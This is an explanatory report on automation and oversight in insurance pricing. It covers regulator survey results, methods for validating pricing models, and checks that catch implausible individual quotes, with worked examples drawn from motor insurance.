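| Assigns the applicant's risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Approves or refuses automatically | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Contributes to a non-automated approval or refusal | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Pricing assumptions are estimates, such as expected death rates, that go into the premium table for everyone. Only 5 of the 47 models set them without a person. In contrast, 29 of 48 models automatically assigned applicants to a risk class, a group that pays the same rates. People therefore mostly decide what each class pays, but checking the death rates, however carefully, will not show them that the software put a healthy applicant in an expensive class.

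Models that are harder to interpret were also more common where fewer people were deciding. Companies reported regression techniques and GLMs for most of the pricing assumptions. They reported only two ensembles (combinations of many models, such as gradient boosting) for pricing assumptions, compared with 27 for risk classes.

The NAIC staff's summary covers pricing and underwriting together and reports few models that only provide information. That is a fair description for risk classes, but 17 of the 47 models for pricing assumptions only provided information.

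The last row of the table includes 11 models that companies described as automation, although the question covered models that contributed to non-automated approvals and refusals. The companies may have meant that the model ran without help and a person then made the decision. "No human intervention on execution" can refer to either running the model or making the decision, so a company's answer depends on which meaning it chose.

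The counts also give every model equal weight, so an automated model that classifies 100,000 applicants a year counts the same as one that helps an actuary set a single assumption. The number of contracts that took each route would be useful, but 55 of 94 life insurers said they did not track contracts issued using AI separately from those that went through full underwriting. The NAIC staff suggest that many of these insurers do keep such records by other means. An insurer without them cannot compare the two groups' later claims, which could help show whether the automated route was misclassifying people.

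### Health insurers

Health insurers reported almost no full automation in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The survey asked each company what percentage of its algorithms, "exclusive of Generalized Linear Models", it classed as automation, augmentation, support or "other". Of 84 companies, 54 put automation at zero and another 27 at 5% or less. The average answer, counting each company equally, was 3% automation, 31% augmentation, 45% support and 21% "other".

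These percentages are shares of algorithms rather than decisions, and they cover everything from fraud detection to marketing. If only one of an insurer's twenty algorithms makes decisions unaided, the insurer can truthfully answer 5%, even if that algorithm makes a million decisions a year. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether it meant decisions by count or by impact. Fourteen companies put all their algorithms under "other", and some companies explained in writing that they did not use AI for decisions.

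Companies answered a separate question about whether they used, planned to use or were exploring AI "to calculate rates or any component of a rate". For individual policies, the most common use, selected by 17 companies, was estimating trends in the use and cost of care. According to Humphreys, no company had put an AI model for calculating rating factors into production.

Yet the same memo gives 37% as the share "in production" for product pricing and plan design. According to the NAIC staff report, that is 22 of 59 answers, after removing companies with no plans in this area, and 22 is only 24% of the 93 companies surveyed. Plan design explains at least part of the apparent contradiction, since eight companies had models in production for designing plans for particular groups of people. The 37% is therefore not the share of health insurers that price with AI, because it leaves out some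 of the surveyed companies and includes plan design.

The health results don't apply well to motor insurance. Federal law lets American health insurers vary the price of an individual plan only by age, area, tobacco use and family size, so they have little use for a complex model of individual risk when setting those prices, whereas a motor insurer can use hundreds of factors.

### Europe and Britain

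The best-known European figures measure how many insurers use AI, not how often a person checks a price. EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation found that half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers were using AI.

The Bank of England and the FCA asked about the autonomy of AI systems in a survey published in November 2024. Of the insurers surveyed, 95% used AI, the highest share of any type of firm. Across all financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey also had a semi-autonomous category for systems that decide by themselves but involve a person in critical or ambiguous cases.

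The 2% is a share of uses across banks, insurers and other firms, including many unrelated to pricing, so it does not mean that people check 98% of automated prices. A motor insurer could also reasonably call its pricing semi-autonomous if its software holds back one quote in 10,000 for an underwriter and nobody sees the rest.

### Overrides, monitoring and validation

To judge whether oversight works, a regulator would want to know how often reviewers change a price (the override rate), how often somebody checks the model's results, and whether the people testing a model are independent of those who built it. None of these surveys appears to have included a question about the override rate in pricing. The NAIC's newer Supplement includes override and escalation rates, but as an example of evidence that an insurer could offer.

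The health survey was the first of the four to include several questions on testing. Humphreys reports the answers as yes or no:

- 63 companies tested for model drift and 25 did not
- 59 audited their AI models and 25 did not
- 64 documented model validation and 20 did not
- 64 documented error analysis and 20 did not

Around a quarter of the companies answered no to each question, which is a high share for large insurers responding to their regulator. The yes answers are harder to interpret, because a company could answer yes whether it checks for drift every day or every two years, and whether its validators are independent or built the model themselves. The answers also cover all of a company's AI, so a company that answered yes may have tested its fraud models but never its pricing models.

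The written answers that NAIC staff collected show that insurers can answer yes while following very different audit practices. Some companies described independent internal audits, while another's AI committee audited models "as needed". One wrote that it had no specific AI audits and relied on its general audit policies.

One company did measure something close to an override rate. It used AI to classify documents and extract data from them, and a daily report recorded whether reviewers had to correct the results. If accuracy fell below a set threshold, the company retrained the model. This is a practical way to notice a deteriorating model, but it counts every correction as a model error and every uncorrected output as correct. If reviewers accepted every output without paying attention, the report would show perfect accuracy.

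Another company mentioned a tool that monitors how long people take to make decisions, to detect automation bias. A reviewer who approves a complicated case in four seconds probably hasn't read it, though a slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read carefully. The company did not say what it had learned from the tool or whether it used the tool in pricing.

Surveys provide slightly more evidence on who is responsible for a fault. Gaffney found that about half of home insurers had documented accountability for the effects of their algorithms, including unintended ones, compared with about a quarter of motor insurers in the earlier survey. Among health insurers, 74% reported practices on accountability for unintended effects in pricing and plan design. The share was higher in each later survey, but the questions and the types of insurer also changed. An insurer may also name someone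 to answer for a wrong price without ensuring that this person hears about it.

### How reliable the answers are

Insurers reported all these figures themselves, and nobody checked them by recalculating a sample of prices or watching a reviewer at work. Insurers have a reason to emphasise human control when their regulator questions them, although the states reduced this pressure in the life and health surveys by agreeing not to use the answers to judge compliance. In announcing the health results, the NAIC said that insurers reported human oversight "integrated into AI-driven decision-making". The insurers' written answers included policies requiring a person to review risky outputs, but these policies are weaker evidence than records of what reviewers caught.

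The answers probably describe fewer separate practices than there are companies, because companies in the same insurance group may share a pricing department. In the health survey, 21 companies gave exactly 5% as their share of automation, and several long written answers appear twice in nearly identical words. The most likely explanation is that sister companies submitted the same response.

In each of the four areas of business, the life report gives the same number of companies that had used AI for less than a year as for more than three years (29 and 29 for pricing). This looks like a copying error, so the table cannot show how much experience life insurers have with these models.

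The meaning of "human involvement" can vary even within a single survey. In its *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions* (2024), the NAIC defines automated decision-making as involving "little to no" human involvement, but the question on percentages counts decisions as automated only if there is no human intervention. A company where a person briefly checks one result in a thousand could count as automated under the definition but not under the question. The surveys also excluded tables of factors and, in the health survey, systems with only preprogrammed rules. These exclusions would cover much of an ordinary rating engine.

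The different definitions and dates also make trends unreliable. InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* says each survey found more enthusiasm for AI than the last, but the share fell from 88% to 70% and then 58% before rising to 92%. Each of the four surveys covered a different group of insurers, and the last two counted GLMs. In the same article, Humphreys acknowledges that the time between the surveys affects the comparison.

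The motor survey, which is the closest to the £475 quote, is five years old, and its three levels may not fit newer systems well. Papers from an NAIC working group in 2026 describe agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps and update other systems directly instead of supporting a person's decision. If such a system changed a discount in the rating engine, it would alter thousands of later quotes, but the insurer could still truthfully report that its pricing model only advises the actuaries.

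## Testing a pricing model before it is used

When an insurer says it has validated a pricing model, it may mean an afternoon with a few charts or several months of work by an independent team. A thorough validation has six steps: checking the data, refitting the model, testing it on claims that were not used to fit it, examining each factor, comparing old and new prices, and testing the rating engine. The order matters because the later tests rely on the earlier ones. For instance, a model that fits faulty data well will pass most statistical tests.

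### The data and an independent refit

A validator starts with the records used to build the model. Total claims should match the insurer's accounts, no policy should appear twice, and the share of blank or extreme entries in each field should be similar to earlier years. The validator also looks for information the insurer won't have when it quotes. A field such as "vehicle written off" predicts claims very well in old records because staff fill it in after the accident.

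A public set of French motor policies, which researchers use to compare pricing methods, shows how much it matters to check the data first. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin, 2021) starts from 678,013 records and reports about 0.101 claims per year of cover. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) first applies a published cleaning procedure, which left only six fewer records, but its test sample has 0.0735 claims per year. Chance cannot explain such a gap in samples of this size, so the cleaning probably changed the claim counts. A model built on the wrong version would misestimate claim frequency by at least a quarter, and testing it on the same records would not reveal the error.

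Exposure, the length of time each policy was in force, also needs checking. Suppose nine drivers complete a year without a claim, while a tenth has a £3,000 accident, writes off the car and cancels after three months. The ten policies provide 9.25 years of cover, so claims cost £324 per year of cover. An analyst who annualises each policy's claims and then takes a simple average gets £1,200, because the tenth policy counts as £12,000 a year. Wüthrich points out that accidents are a common reason for ending a policy early, and he weights by exposure throughout.

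Next, the validator builds a reference model, often a plain GLM, from the raw records without using the developers' code. If its prices are close to the new model's for most customers but 40% apart for drivers of electric vans, the validator knows to investigate that group. The 65% gap between the two aircraft models that Chalk and colleagues fitted appeared in a group defined partly by the two fields they had prepared badly.

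A refit can expose coding mistakes and badly fitted groups. It cannot expose an error in source records that both models share.

### Deviance on unseen claims

A flexible model can overfit, matching its training data so closely that it learns the random pattern of past accidents. Validators therefore test it on policies that the developers did not use. If they choose these policies at random from the same years, the test reveals overfitting but not drift, because claim costs and driving habits are the same in both samples. Testing on the most recent year gives some warning of drift, but only if it has already begun.

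The usual overall measure of error is deviance. For claim frequency it is

D = 2 × Σ v [p − y + y ln(y/p)] / Σ v

where, for each policy, v is the years of cover, y is the actual number of claims per year and p is the predicted number. The term with the logarithm is zero if there are no claims. A driver with a prediction of 0.08 adds 0.16 to the sum after a claim-free year and 3.21 after a year with one claim. With a prediction of 0.50, the same two outcomes would add 1.00 and 0.39. Over many drivers, the true frequency gives the lowest total. For the average cost of a claim, actuaries often use the gamma version, 2[(y − p)/p − ln(y/p)], which measures errors relative to the predicted cost.

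Wüthrich compared several models on 67,801 French policies that he had kept out of the fitting:

| Model | Deviance | Improvement on one price for all | Average predicted frequency (actual: 7.35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same frequency for everyone | 0.4797 | – | – |
| GLM | 0.4544 | 5.3% | 7.40% |
| Neural network | 0.4462 | 7.0% | 7.31% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.4437 | 7.5% | 7.38% |

Gradient boosting had a deviance 0.0024 lower than the neural network's. Resampling the test policies gave an estimated standard deviation of about 0.0006 for this difference, so it is unlikely to be luck. Even the best model had a deviance only 7.5% lower than charging every driver the same price would, because most drivers have no accident in a given year and chance largely determines who does. A validator can use deviance to compare two models, but a deviance of 0.44 does not mean much by itself.

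Deviance also barely changes when a model is wrong about a small group. Suppose 1% of the portfolio are drivers who average 0.10 claims, but the model predicts 0.08 for them, as in the earlier example of a badly fitted model. The insurer undercharges each of these drivers by £100, but the expected deviance rises by only 0.00005, less than a tenth of the sampling error in Wüthrich's comparison.

### Ranking and calibration

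A pricing model has to rank customers by risk and also charge the right amount at each level. The Gini index measures only the ranking. The validator sorts policies from the highest price to the lowest and plots the cumulative share of claims against the cumulative share of cover. If the model ranks well, the first 10% of cover accounts for far more than 10% of claims, and the curve rises above the diagonal. The index is

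Gini = A / B

where A is the area between this curve and the diagonal, and B is the same area after sorting by the actual claims. Wüthrich obtained 0.367 for gradient boosting and 0.357 for the neural network, a difference of about three standard deviations.

Calibration concerns the amount. For pure premiums, the condition is

E[claim cost | price p] = p

Customers with a pure premium of £320 should cost the insurer £320 in claims on average. Actuaries call this autocalibration, because the price defines the groups. The following invented example has four groups of 1,000 drivers, and every claim costs £4,000.

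| Group | Claims in the year | Cost per driver | Model A's price | Model B's price | Actual-to-expected ratio, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | £200 | £200 | £230 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 75 | £300 | £300 | £330 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 100 | £400 | £400 | £440 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 175 | £700 | £700 | £600 | 1.17 |

Both models charge £400 on average and put the groups in the same order, so both have a Gini index of 0.28. But model B undercharges every driver in group 4 by £100 and recovers the money from the other three groups. A lift chart shows this error. To draw one, the validator sorts policies by price into bands, usually ten or twenty, with equal amounts of cover, and plots each band's average price and average claim cost. Steeper lines mean the model separates risks better, and a gap between the lines means it is miscalibrated.

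The boosted model that Charpentier and colleagues fitted to the French data predicted an average of 0.082 claims a year, 19% below the portfolio average of 0.101. They corrected it by averaging actual claims among policies with similar predictions, which raised the average prediction to 0.104. The rank correlation between the old and new predictions was 0.99, so both versions would have passed a check of ranking alone.

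They attribute such shortfalls to training that minimises deviance without requiring predicted and actual totals to match. A Poisson GLM with the usual logarithmic link automatically matches the totals on its training data, both overall and for each category of a factor. But their boosted model had only 30 trees. Wüthrich allowed up to 3,000 and got almost exactly the right total without a correction, so boosting does not always cause a shortfall. Their 19% figure is also approximate, because they averaged predictions as if every policy had lasted a full year.

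The Gini index is more useful once a model has passed a calibration check, because an autocalibrated price can't have a higher index than the true expected cost. Wüthrich proves this in *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022).

Wüthrich's guide also tests prices with a deliberate fault. He simulated 100,000 policies with pure premiums between 800 and 1,200, and made the prices about 42 too low below 1,000 and 25 too high above it. The prices passed a calibration check that counted every policy equally, but an exposure-weighted chart with ten bands clearly showed the error. This fault was relatively easy to detect because it affected every policy. In a small group, chance can easily hide a larger error. If a model predicts 0.08 claims per year of cover and the true rate is 0.10, a validator who investigates gaps of at least two standard deviations needs about 2,400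 years of cover in that group to have a 90% chance of detecting the error. A validator who examines 50 groups can also expect two or three to show a gap that large by chance.

A formal test replaces judgement by eye with a probability. *Auto-Calibration Tests for Discrete Finite Regression Functions* (2024) provides three such tests for tariffs with a limited number of different prices. It does not examine their power, the chance that they detect a miscalibrated model, so a pass is only weak evidence that a model is well calibrated.

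### Examining each factor

A model can be calibrated at every price and still misprice whole groups. If half the drivers quoted £400 live in towns and average £500 in claims, and the other half live in villages and average £300, claims at that price average £400. The validator therefore calculates the ratio of actual to expected claims for each level of each factor, and for combinations that matter, such as age with type of car. Multicalibration, a stricter condition than calibration, requires E[claim cost | price p, group g] = p for every group the insurer chooses to check, but a model that meets it can still misprice groups that nobody thought to define.

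Claims data are thin in many corners of a tariff, so validators also test whether prices are reasonable. They take a real customer, change one answer and recalculate the price. Three rules are common:

- The price should not fall as the number of past claims rises.
- Neighbouring ages should not have very different prices without a reason.
- Extreme but possible customers should get defensible prices.

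The validator needs to check the first rule customer by customer. If a second claim adds £40 for 90% of drivers and takes off £60 for the rest, the average price rises by £30, and the reductions don't appear in a chart of averages. The validator must also keep each customer's details consistent. A driver with a new claim may lose years of no-claims discount, so changing only the claim count can produce a combination of details that no real driver could have.

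For the second rule, suppose 24-year-olds pay £900, 25-year-olds £650 and 26-year-olds £840. There is no obvious reason for 25-year-olds to be so much safer than people a year older, so the most likely explanation is random variation in a few claims. If the price instead stayed low after 25, the drop might reflect the tariff's age bands, and the validator could ask whether the claims justify such a large step.

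Testing a model on extreme customers shows how it behaves beyond its data. If a GLM without mileage bands raises the price by 1% for every extra 1,000 miles, a courier who drives 200,000 miles more than average pays over seven times as much. With boosted trees, the price levels off after the highest mileage split, while neural networks are less predictable. In a small experiment outside insurance, *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) fitted ordinary networks to noisy data from a steadily rising curve. The fitted curves fell in places and behaved erratically where data were missing. Referring quotes for extreme customers to an underwriter may be the defensible choice.

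American state regulators examine some of this evidence in rate filings. The legal news site JD Supra reports that an NAIC committee adopted the white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* in December 2020. The NAIC describes it as guidance that does not change legal standards. NAIC (2023) considers information on the data, variables, assumptions and goodness of fit necessary to begin reviewing a generalised additive model, which adds up a curve for each characteristic. Reviewers usually request the most detailed evidence only if they have serious concerns about the rates. The NAIC warns that some items on its list, such as p-values, may not exist for models other than GLMs. States can also ask NAIC staff for a technical review, but under the NAIC (2025) manual the staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model.

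### Models that must obey the rules

Developers can build some of these rules into the model. For example, a model is monotonic in past claims if its price never falls as the number of past claims rises. In gradient boosting, the software can reject any split that would break this rule and keep later splits within bounds that preserve it. A neural network is monotonic if all its weights are positive and it uses suitable functions between layers. For an ordinary network, *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) notes that proving monotonicity after training is still difficult. It is easier to train on pairs of customers in which the one with more claims must get the higher price, but *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) warns that this generally guarantees the rule only for the sampled pairs.

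Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, treat smoothness and monotonicity as practical requirements for an insurer. Their model gives each characteristic, and each selected pair of characteristics, its own small neural network and combines the results. An actuary can plot each network's effect exactly, as with a GLM factor. Training minimises

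average prediction error + Σ ω × penalty

with a penalty for each requirement and a weight ω that determines how much accuracy the developers will give up for it.

Whether a constraint makes prices less accurate depends on whether the rule it enforces is true. If future claims really do rise with past claims, requiring prices to do the same removes mostly noise. The 2015 paper cites a simulation with four characteristics and only 400 training samples in which enforcing monotonicity reduced both bias and variance. But suppose a developer requires that prices never rise with age, while drivers in their sixties cost £250 and an equally large group over eighty costs £400. The model can then do no better than charge both groups £325, which is £75 too much for the younger drivers and £75 too little for the older ones.

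Laub and colleagues report that their constrained model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons on synthetic and real insurance data. This is good evidence that sensible rules need not make a model much worse. But the comparisons are between whole models, so they don't show how much a single rule reduces accuracy. A validator can measure this directly by fitting the insurer's model with and without the rule and comparing deviance on unseen claims. If the constrained version is much worse, the rule may be wrong.

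### SHAP values

Validators cannot read a boosted model factor by factor, so many use SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the customer's characteristics. The method starts from a baseline, adds the characteristics one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. Since the order affects the result, it averages each characteristic's effect over all possible orders.

SHAP values explain the £120 difference in pure premium between the driver at £320 and a baseline driver at £200. The age factor of 1.25 adds £50 if applied before the area factor of 1.28 and £64 if applied after it, so its SHAP value is the average, £57. The same method gives £63 for area, and the two values add up to £120.

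For a whole portfolio, the validator can plot age's contribution to the price against age and look for jumps, or list the characteristics that contribute most to the highest prices. A large contribution from a field that should hardly matter, such as the day of the week the customer asked for the quote, is a good reason to look for an error in the data.

SHAP values explain the model's output but do not test whether it is right. If the driver's mileage is wrongly entered as 80,000, the SHAP value for mileage is £232. This correctly shows where the extra cost comes from, but the value would be the same for someone who really drives that far. The value for age also rises, from £57 to £84, because the unchanged age factor of 1.25 now applies to a larger amount. Calculating the values on a logarithmic scale avoids this in a multiplicative model, but makes the results harder to explain in pounds.

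Related characteristics, such as a driver's age and experience, cause a more fundamental problem for SHAP values. To leave out a driver's age, the software has to substitute ages from other customers. If it picks those customers at random, it may combine an age of 18 with 30 years of driving experience and make the model price a person who cannot exist. If it picks only similar customers, it may attribute part of a prediction to age even though the model based the prediction entirely on experience. Two validators can therefore get different SHAP values from the same model and both be correct under their own method.

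Laub and colleagues raise two wider objections to methods that explain a model after training, including SHAP. The explanations can misrepresent how the model works, and developers can manipulate a model so that these methods fail to show the relationships it uses. Manipulation matters most when an outside vendor supplies both the model and the explanation. Changing a customer's details and recalculating the price is a useful check because it tests the model's actual output.

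### Comparing old and new prices

In a dislocation analysis, the insurer prices its current customers under the old and new tariffs, using the same date and the same answers. Suppose it has 250,000 policies and the average price rises by 1%, from £500 to £505, but the prices of 1,000 policies (0.4%) rise by more than half. If each of those goes up by £280, together they add £280,000, or 0.2%, to a total premium of £125 million. The average barely reflects these increases, so the pricing committee might approve the 1% rise without much discussion.

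The validator first looks for what the 1,000 policies have in common. The field for years since the driver got a licence is blank on 870 of them, compared with 1,250 policies (0.5%) in the whole portfolio. That is far too many for a coincidence, but it does not yet prove that the blank field is the cause, because customers with a blank field may differ in other ways.

The validator next changes one part of the tariff at a time. Restoring the old treatment of blanks, with everything else unchanged, removes all 870 policies from the list. The validator then works through a single case, which shows that the model is sound but was implemented wrongly. The old tariff gave blanks a factor of 1.00, and the driver paid £475. The approved new model gives them 1.02, but the rating engine has no row for blanks and uses the first row in the table, "less than one year", with a factor of 1.70. The pure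 premium becomes £544 and the price (£544 + £60) / 0.8 = £755, a rise of 59%.

Another 90 policies belong to drivers under 25 with powerful cars, whom the new model rates as much riskier. They made 18 claims last year, compared with the 12 the old model predicted. Chance could explain that difference, so the validator checks earlier years and the reference model before accepting the steep price increases. The last 40 customers lose two discounts at once. The committee approved each withdrawal separately and now has to decide whether it wants the combined effect.

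The same investigation should cover the largest price cuts, since customers who pay too little do not complain.

Dislocation analysis is good at finding implementation faults and unexpected combinations of rules, provided that the new prices come from a test copy of the real engine. It misses any fault that both tariffs share. If repair costs have risen by 10% and neither tariff reflects this, no price changes and the report shows no problem. Current customers may also differ from the people who will ask for quotes. An insurer that has never covered electric vans has no old prices for them to compare with the new ones.

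### Testing the rating engine

In the final step, the validator uses the approved model and rules to calculate prices independently, then compares them with the engine's prices. For a GLM tariff, the two sets should agree to the penny, apart from rounding. If the engine gives £561 where the approved factors give £475, the validator can quickly find that the age factor is 1.52 when it should be 1.25.

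The choice of test customers matters more than their number. If the model applies the wrong factor to an age band containing one driver in 1,000, a random sample of 500 quotes has a 61% chance of missing the error. A single quote for a driver in that band would find it. Twenty factors with ten levels each have too many combinations to test in full, but about 200 quotes are enough to try every level once. A few hundred well-chosen quotes can cover every pair of levels, which would reveal two discounts that should not apply together. The test set should also include blank fields, values on either side of each band's boundary, and customers for whom a cap and a floor conflict.

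An insurer that approximates a boosted model with a table of factors cannot expect an exact match, so it should repeat the deviance and calibration tests on the table's prices, which are what customers will pay. If the boosted model is well calibrated but the table smooths away the extra risk of young drivers in powerful cars, testing only the boosted model will not reveal that the table underprices those drivers.

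If the pricing engine produces the same prices as the model, this proves only that the insurer has implemented what it approved. The test doesn't detect a badly fitted factor in the model or a wrong mileage that a customer enters later.

### Language models that build or check tariffs

Recent research uses large language models in pricing, which adds new things to test. In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) describe each French motor policyholder in a short text. A language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a GLM uses them to predict claim frequency. The method outperformed an ordinary GLM, especially when data were scarce. With larger samples, the result depended on the language model and on how many numbers represented each text.

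The final model is a GLM, but its factors apply to abstract numbers instead of age or area, which makes it much harder than usual for an actuary to interpret. The predictions also changed whenever the researchers added a field outside the standard template, so a remark about how the customer prefers to be contacted could alter the price. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko conclude that insurers must control the wording. An engine test therefore needs to compare the exact text sent to the language model as well as the final price.

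*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) considers using several language-model agents to prepare the data, develop a risk model, validate it and interpret the results. It describes this use in actuarial work as largely unexplored, and warns that agents can invent information and give different answers on different runs. It proposes a system to monitor the agents' uncertainty as they work.

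Such agents could take over tedious parts of validation, such as comparing thousands of factors with the approved documents. But if the agents that build and check the tariff use the same language model, both may make the same wrong assumption about a field. To measure this risk before relying on them, an insurer can plant known faults, such as a swapped vehicle code or a wrong age factor, and count how many the checking agent reports over repeated runs.

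## Spotting a single implausible price

Tests before launch could not have stopped the £835 quote, because the tariff was sound and the wrong mileage arrived later. To catch the error, software has to check the quote just before the customer sees it. It can then release the quote, ask the customer a question or pass the case to an underwriter.

### Checking the answers first

The simplest check looks at the customer's answers before the engine prices them. Each field has a permitted range, and further rules link the fields. For example, a 20-year-old cannot have held a licence for ten years. A mileage limit of 100,000 would miss the driver's 80,000, while a limit of 50,000 would catch it but also block a few couriers who really drive that far. Instead of refusing the answer, the form can ask whether the customer really drives 80,000 miles a year, or about 220 a day, so that someone who typed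 an extra zero will probably notice the mistake.

A range check won't catch a driver who types 18,000 miles a year instead of 8,000, because plenty of people drive that far. The insurer needs mileage data from another source to find this error. Most British cars over three years old have an annual roadworthiness test that records the odometer reading, so two readings a year apart give a good estimate of the true mileage.

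Insurers can also compare a customer's successive quotes to see which answers changed. EXL, which sells data analysis to insurers, reports that motor customers who cut their premium by more than 30% by changing their answers had a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) 5–10% higher than those who cut it by less. If customers lowered their premiums by 30% with false answers and their claims stayed the same, their loss ratio would rise by 43%. The much smaller gap suggests that many were correcting mistakes or choosing less cover rather than lying.

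Rules like these cost little to run. The main expense is lost sales, since every extra question gives customers another reason to abandon the form.

### Floors and caps

A floor and a cap limit the price after the engine has calculated it:

price shown = min(cap, max(floor, calculated price))

A cap of £5,000 would miss an implausible quote of £835, while a cap low enough to catch it, such as £800, would also block every correct quote above £800. Limits for smaller groups work better. For example, the insurer could hold back any quote higher than 99.9% of past quotes for drivers of the same age with the same type of car.

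Limits can also apply to the numbers that feed the price. Harjani (2026), in *We're Not Just Monitoring Input Data. We're Monitoring What the Models Output*, describes how the insurer Nirvana checks the risk scores that its pricing engine uses. Each score must fall within a valid range, and a minimum share of customers must have one. He acknowledges that a plausible but wrong score for one customer passes these checks, and he gives no detection rates.

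A cap that changes the price, instead of holding the quote back, can hide a fault. Suppose a misplaced decimal point turns the mileage factor of 1.9 into 19. The pure premium becomes £6,080 and the calculated price £7,675, which is obviously absurd. With a cap of £2,000, the customer sees £2,000, which some young drivers do pay. Floors can do more damage because the customer is likely to accept the quote. If a factor of 1.00 becomes 0.01, the calculated price is £79, and a floor of £200 raises it to £200, which is still an attractive offer. The insurer still expects £320 of claims, £60 of expenses and £20 of commission, so it loses £200 on average.

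The engine should store the price before and after each limit is applied, and flag any large difference. Someone should also watch how many quotes reach a limit. If the cap normally applies to 40 quotes a day and one morning it applies to 400, the tariff or its data have probably changed. A steady count doesn't show that every price is right, because one customer's typing error adds only one to it.

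### Last year's price

For a renewal, the insurer can flag the price if

|ln(P / (L × g))| > t

where P is the new price, L is last year's price, g is the average change across the portfolio and t is the tolerance. If the driver paid £460 last year and prices have risen by 3%, the expected renewal price is £474. At £835 the driver would pay 76% more than that. A tolerance of 0.4 allows a rise of 49% or a fall of 33%, so the quote fails.

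This check finds sudden changes in a customer's data, but it doesn't work for new customers and misses old errors. If the file has wrongly shown 80,000 miles since the first policy, last year's price was wrong too and £835 looks normal. The check also flags customers whose price rose because they bought a faster car or had an accident. Walmart considered a similar rule for its online shop, flagging prices a few standard deviations from their historical average. *Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* (Ramakrishnan and Li, 2019) reports that the rule produced many false positives because online prices fluctuate so much.

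An insurer can reduce the false alarms by recalculating the price from last year's answers using today's tariff. Any difference between that price and this year's quote comes from answers that changed, which the software can list. If only the mileage has changed, from 8,000 to 80,000, the reviewer knows to ask about that figure.

Nirvana makes a similar comparison over a much shorter period. If a customer's data have not changed since yesterday, the risk score should be nearly the same today. Harjani says this comparison reveals jobs that appear to run successfully but calculate scores from out-of-date data.

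### A second opinion from a reference model

The reference model that a validator builds before launch can also price live quotes. The usual comparison is

z = ln(P / R) / s

where R is the reference model's price and s is the standard deviation of ln(P/R) among sound quotes. The logarithm treats a price of twice the reference and a price of half the reference as equally far away. If s is 0.15, the two models typically differ by about 15%. For the driver, ln(835/475) is 0.56, or 3.8 standard deviations. A threshold of three would flag any price below £303 or above £745.

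Applying the same calculation to faults from earlier examples shows how large an error must be for this check to detect it. The table assumes that the reference model returns the sound price.

| Fault | Price charged | Sound price | Log ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage of 80,000 instead of 8,000 | £835 | £475 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| Blank licence field treated as "less than one year" | £755 | £475 | 0.46 | 3.1 |
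| Group's claim frequency set too low | £475 | £575 | −0.19 | −1.3 |
| Wrong age factor in the engine | £561 | £475 | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Two discounts instead of one | £385 | £428 | −0.11 | −0.7 |

The last three faults may affect thousands of customers, but none of the prices they produce is odd enough to fail a check by itself. Insurers have to find these faults by testing the engine or looking at many quotes together.

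Even the first row assumes, generously, that the reference model receives the correct mileage. If it receives the same wrong mileage, it might return £810. The log ratio is then 0.03, only 0.2 standard deviations, and the quote passes because both models share the error. The comparison helps detect wrong data only if the reference model gets its mileage from an independent source, such as the odometer records.

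Without such a source, the insurer could leave mileage out of the reference model. Suppose this model also returns £475. It cannot account for drivers who really cover long distances, so the usual spread between the models grows, perhaps from 0.15 to 0.25. The quote is then only 2.3 standard deviations from the reference price, so a threshold of three does not flag it.

Ramakrishnan and Li tested a related check on Walmart's products. It used five log ratios, each comparing a figure such as the current price with the item's cost, and added up their squared distances from normal. In a test set with one fault per 1,000 items, it found 23% of the faults, and 29% of the items it flagged were faulty. The check took less than a tenth of a millisecond per item, so Walmart used it to block live prices even though slower methods were more accurate. Insurers would also have to maintain a second tariff,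 but that takes little extra work if they already have one for validation.

### Similar customers

The software can also compare a price with those quoted to similar customers. It finds, say, the 50 most similar recent quotes and flags the new one if its price differs from their median by more than a set percentage.

The result depends on which customers the software treats as similar. If it matches on mileage, it compares the driver with others who entered about 80,000, and £835 looks ordinary. If it ignores mileage and matches on age, area and car, the price stands out, but so does the correct price for a high-mileage courier. The method also misses a fault that affects all the similar customers, such as a wrong factor for their age band. Finding similar customers among millions of quotes can be slow, and Ramakrishnan and Li rejected several such methods for that reason.

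Amazon has tested a more elaborate version on retail products. In *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection*, Sartipi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to select comparable products, judge whether each was better or worse than the product being checked, and decide whether that product cost too much. A setting controlled how large a price difference had to be to count as evidence.

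| Minimum price difference | Overpriced products found | Precision | Difficult but sound products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 67% | 47% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% | 24% |
| 75% | 0% | – | 5% |

The first two results come from a set of 40 products, half of them overpriced, so one or two products could change the percentages noticeably. The last column comes from 185 products that Amazon's existing systems had wrongly flagged. The trade-off would also apply to insurance, but the percentages probably would not, because drivers are harder to compare than products such as kettles. Two drivers who look alike on a form may have very different claims records.

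### Changing one answer

The validators' test of changing one answer and recalculating the price also works on live quotes. If adding a claim lowers a driver's price, at least one of the two prices must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct price. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020) proposes building new test cases from earlier ones that appeared to succeed, and notes that the method also works in production.

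For a characteristic that should never lower the price, the rule is

f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) whenever a ≤ a′

where f is the price, a is the characteristic and b is everything else about the customer. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) calls this individual monotonicity.

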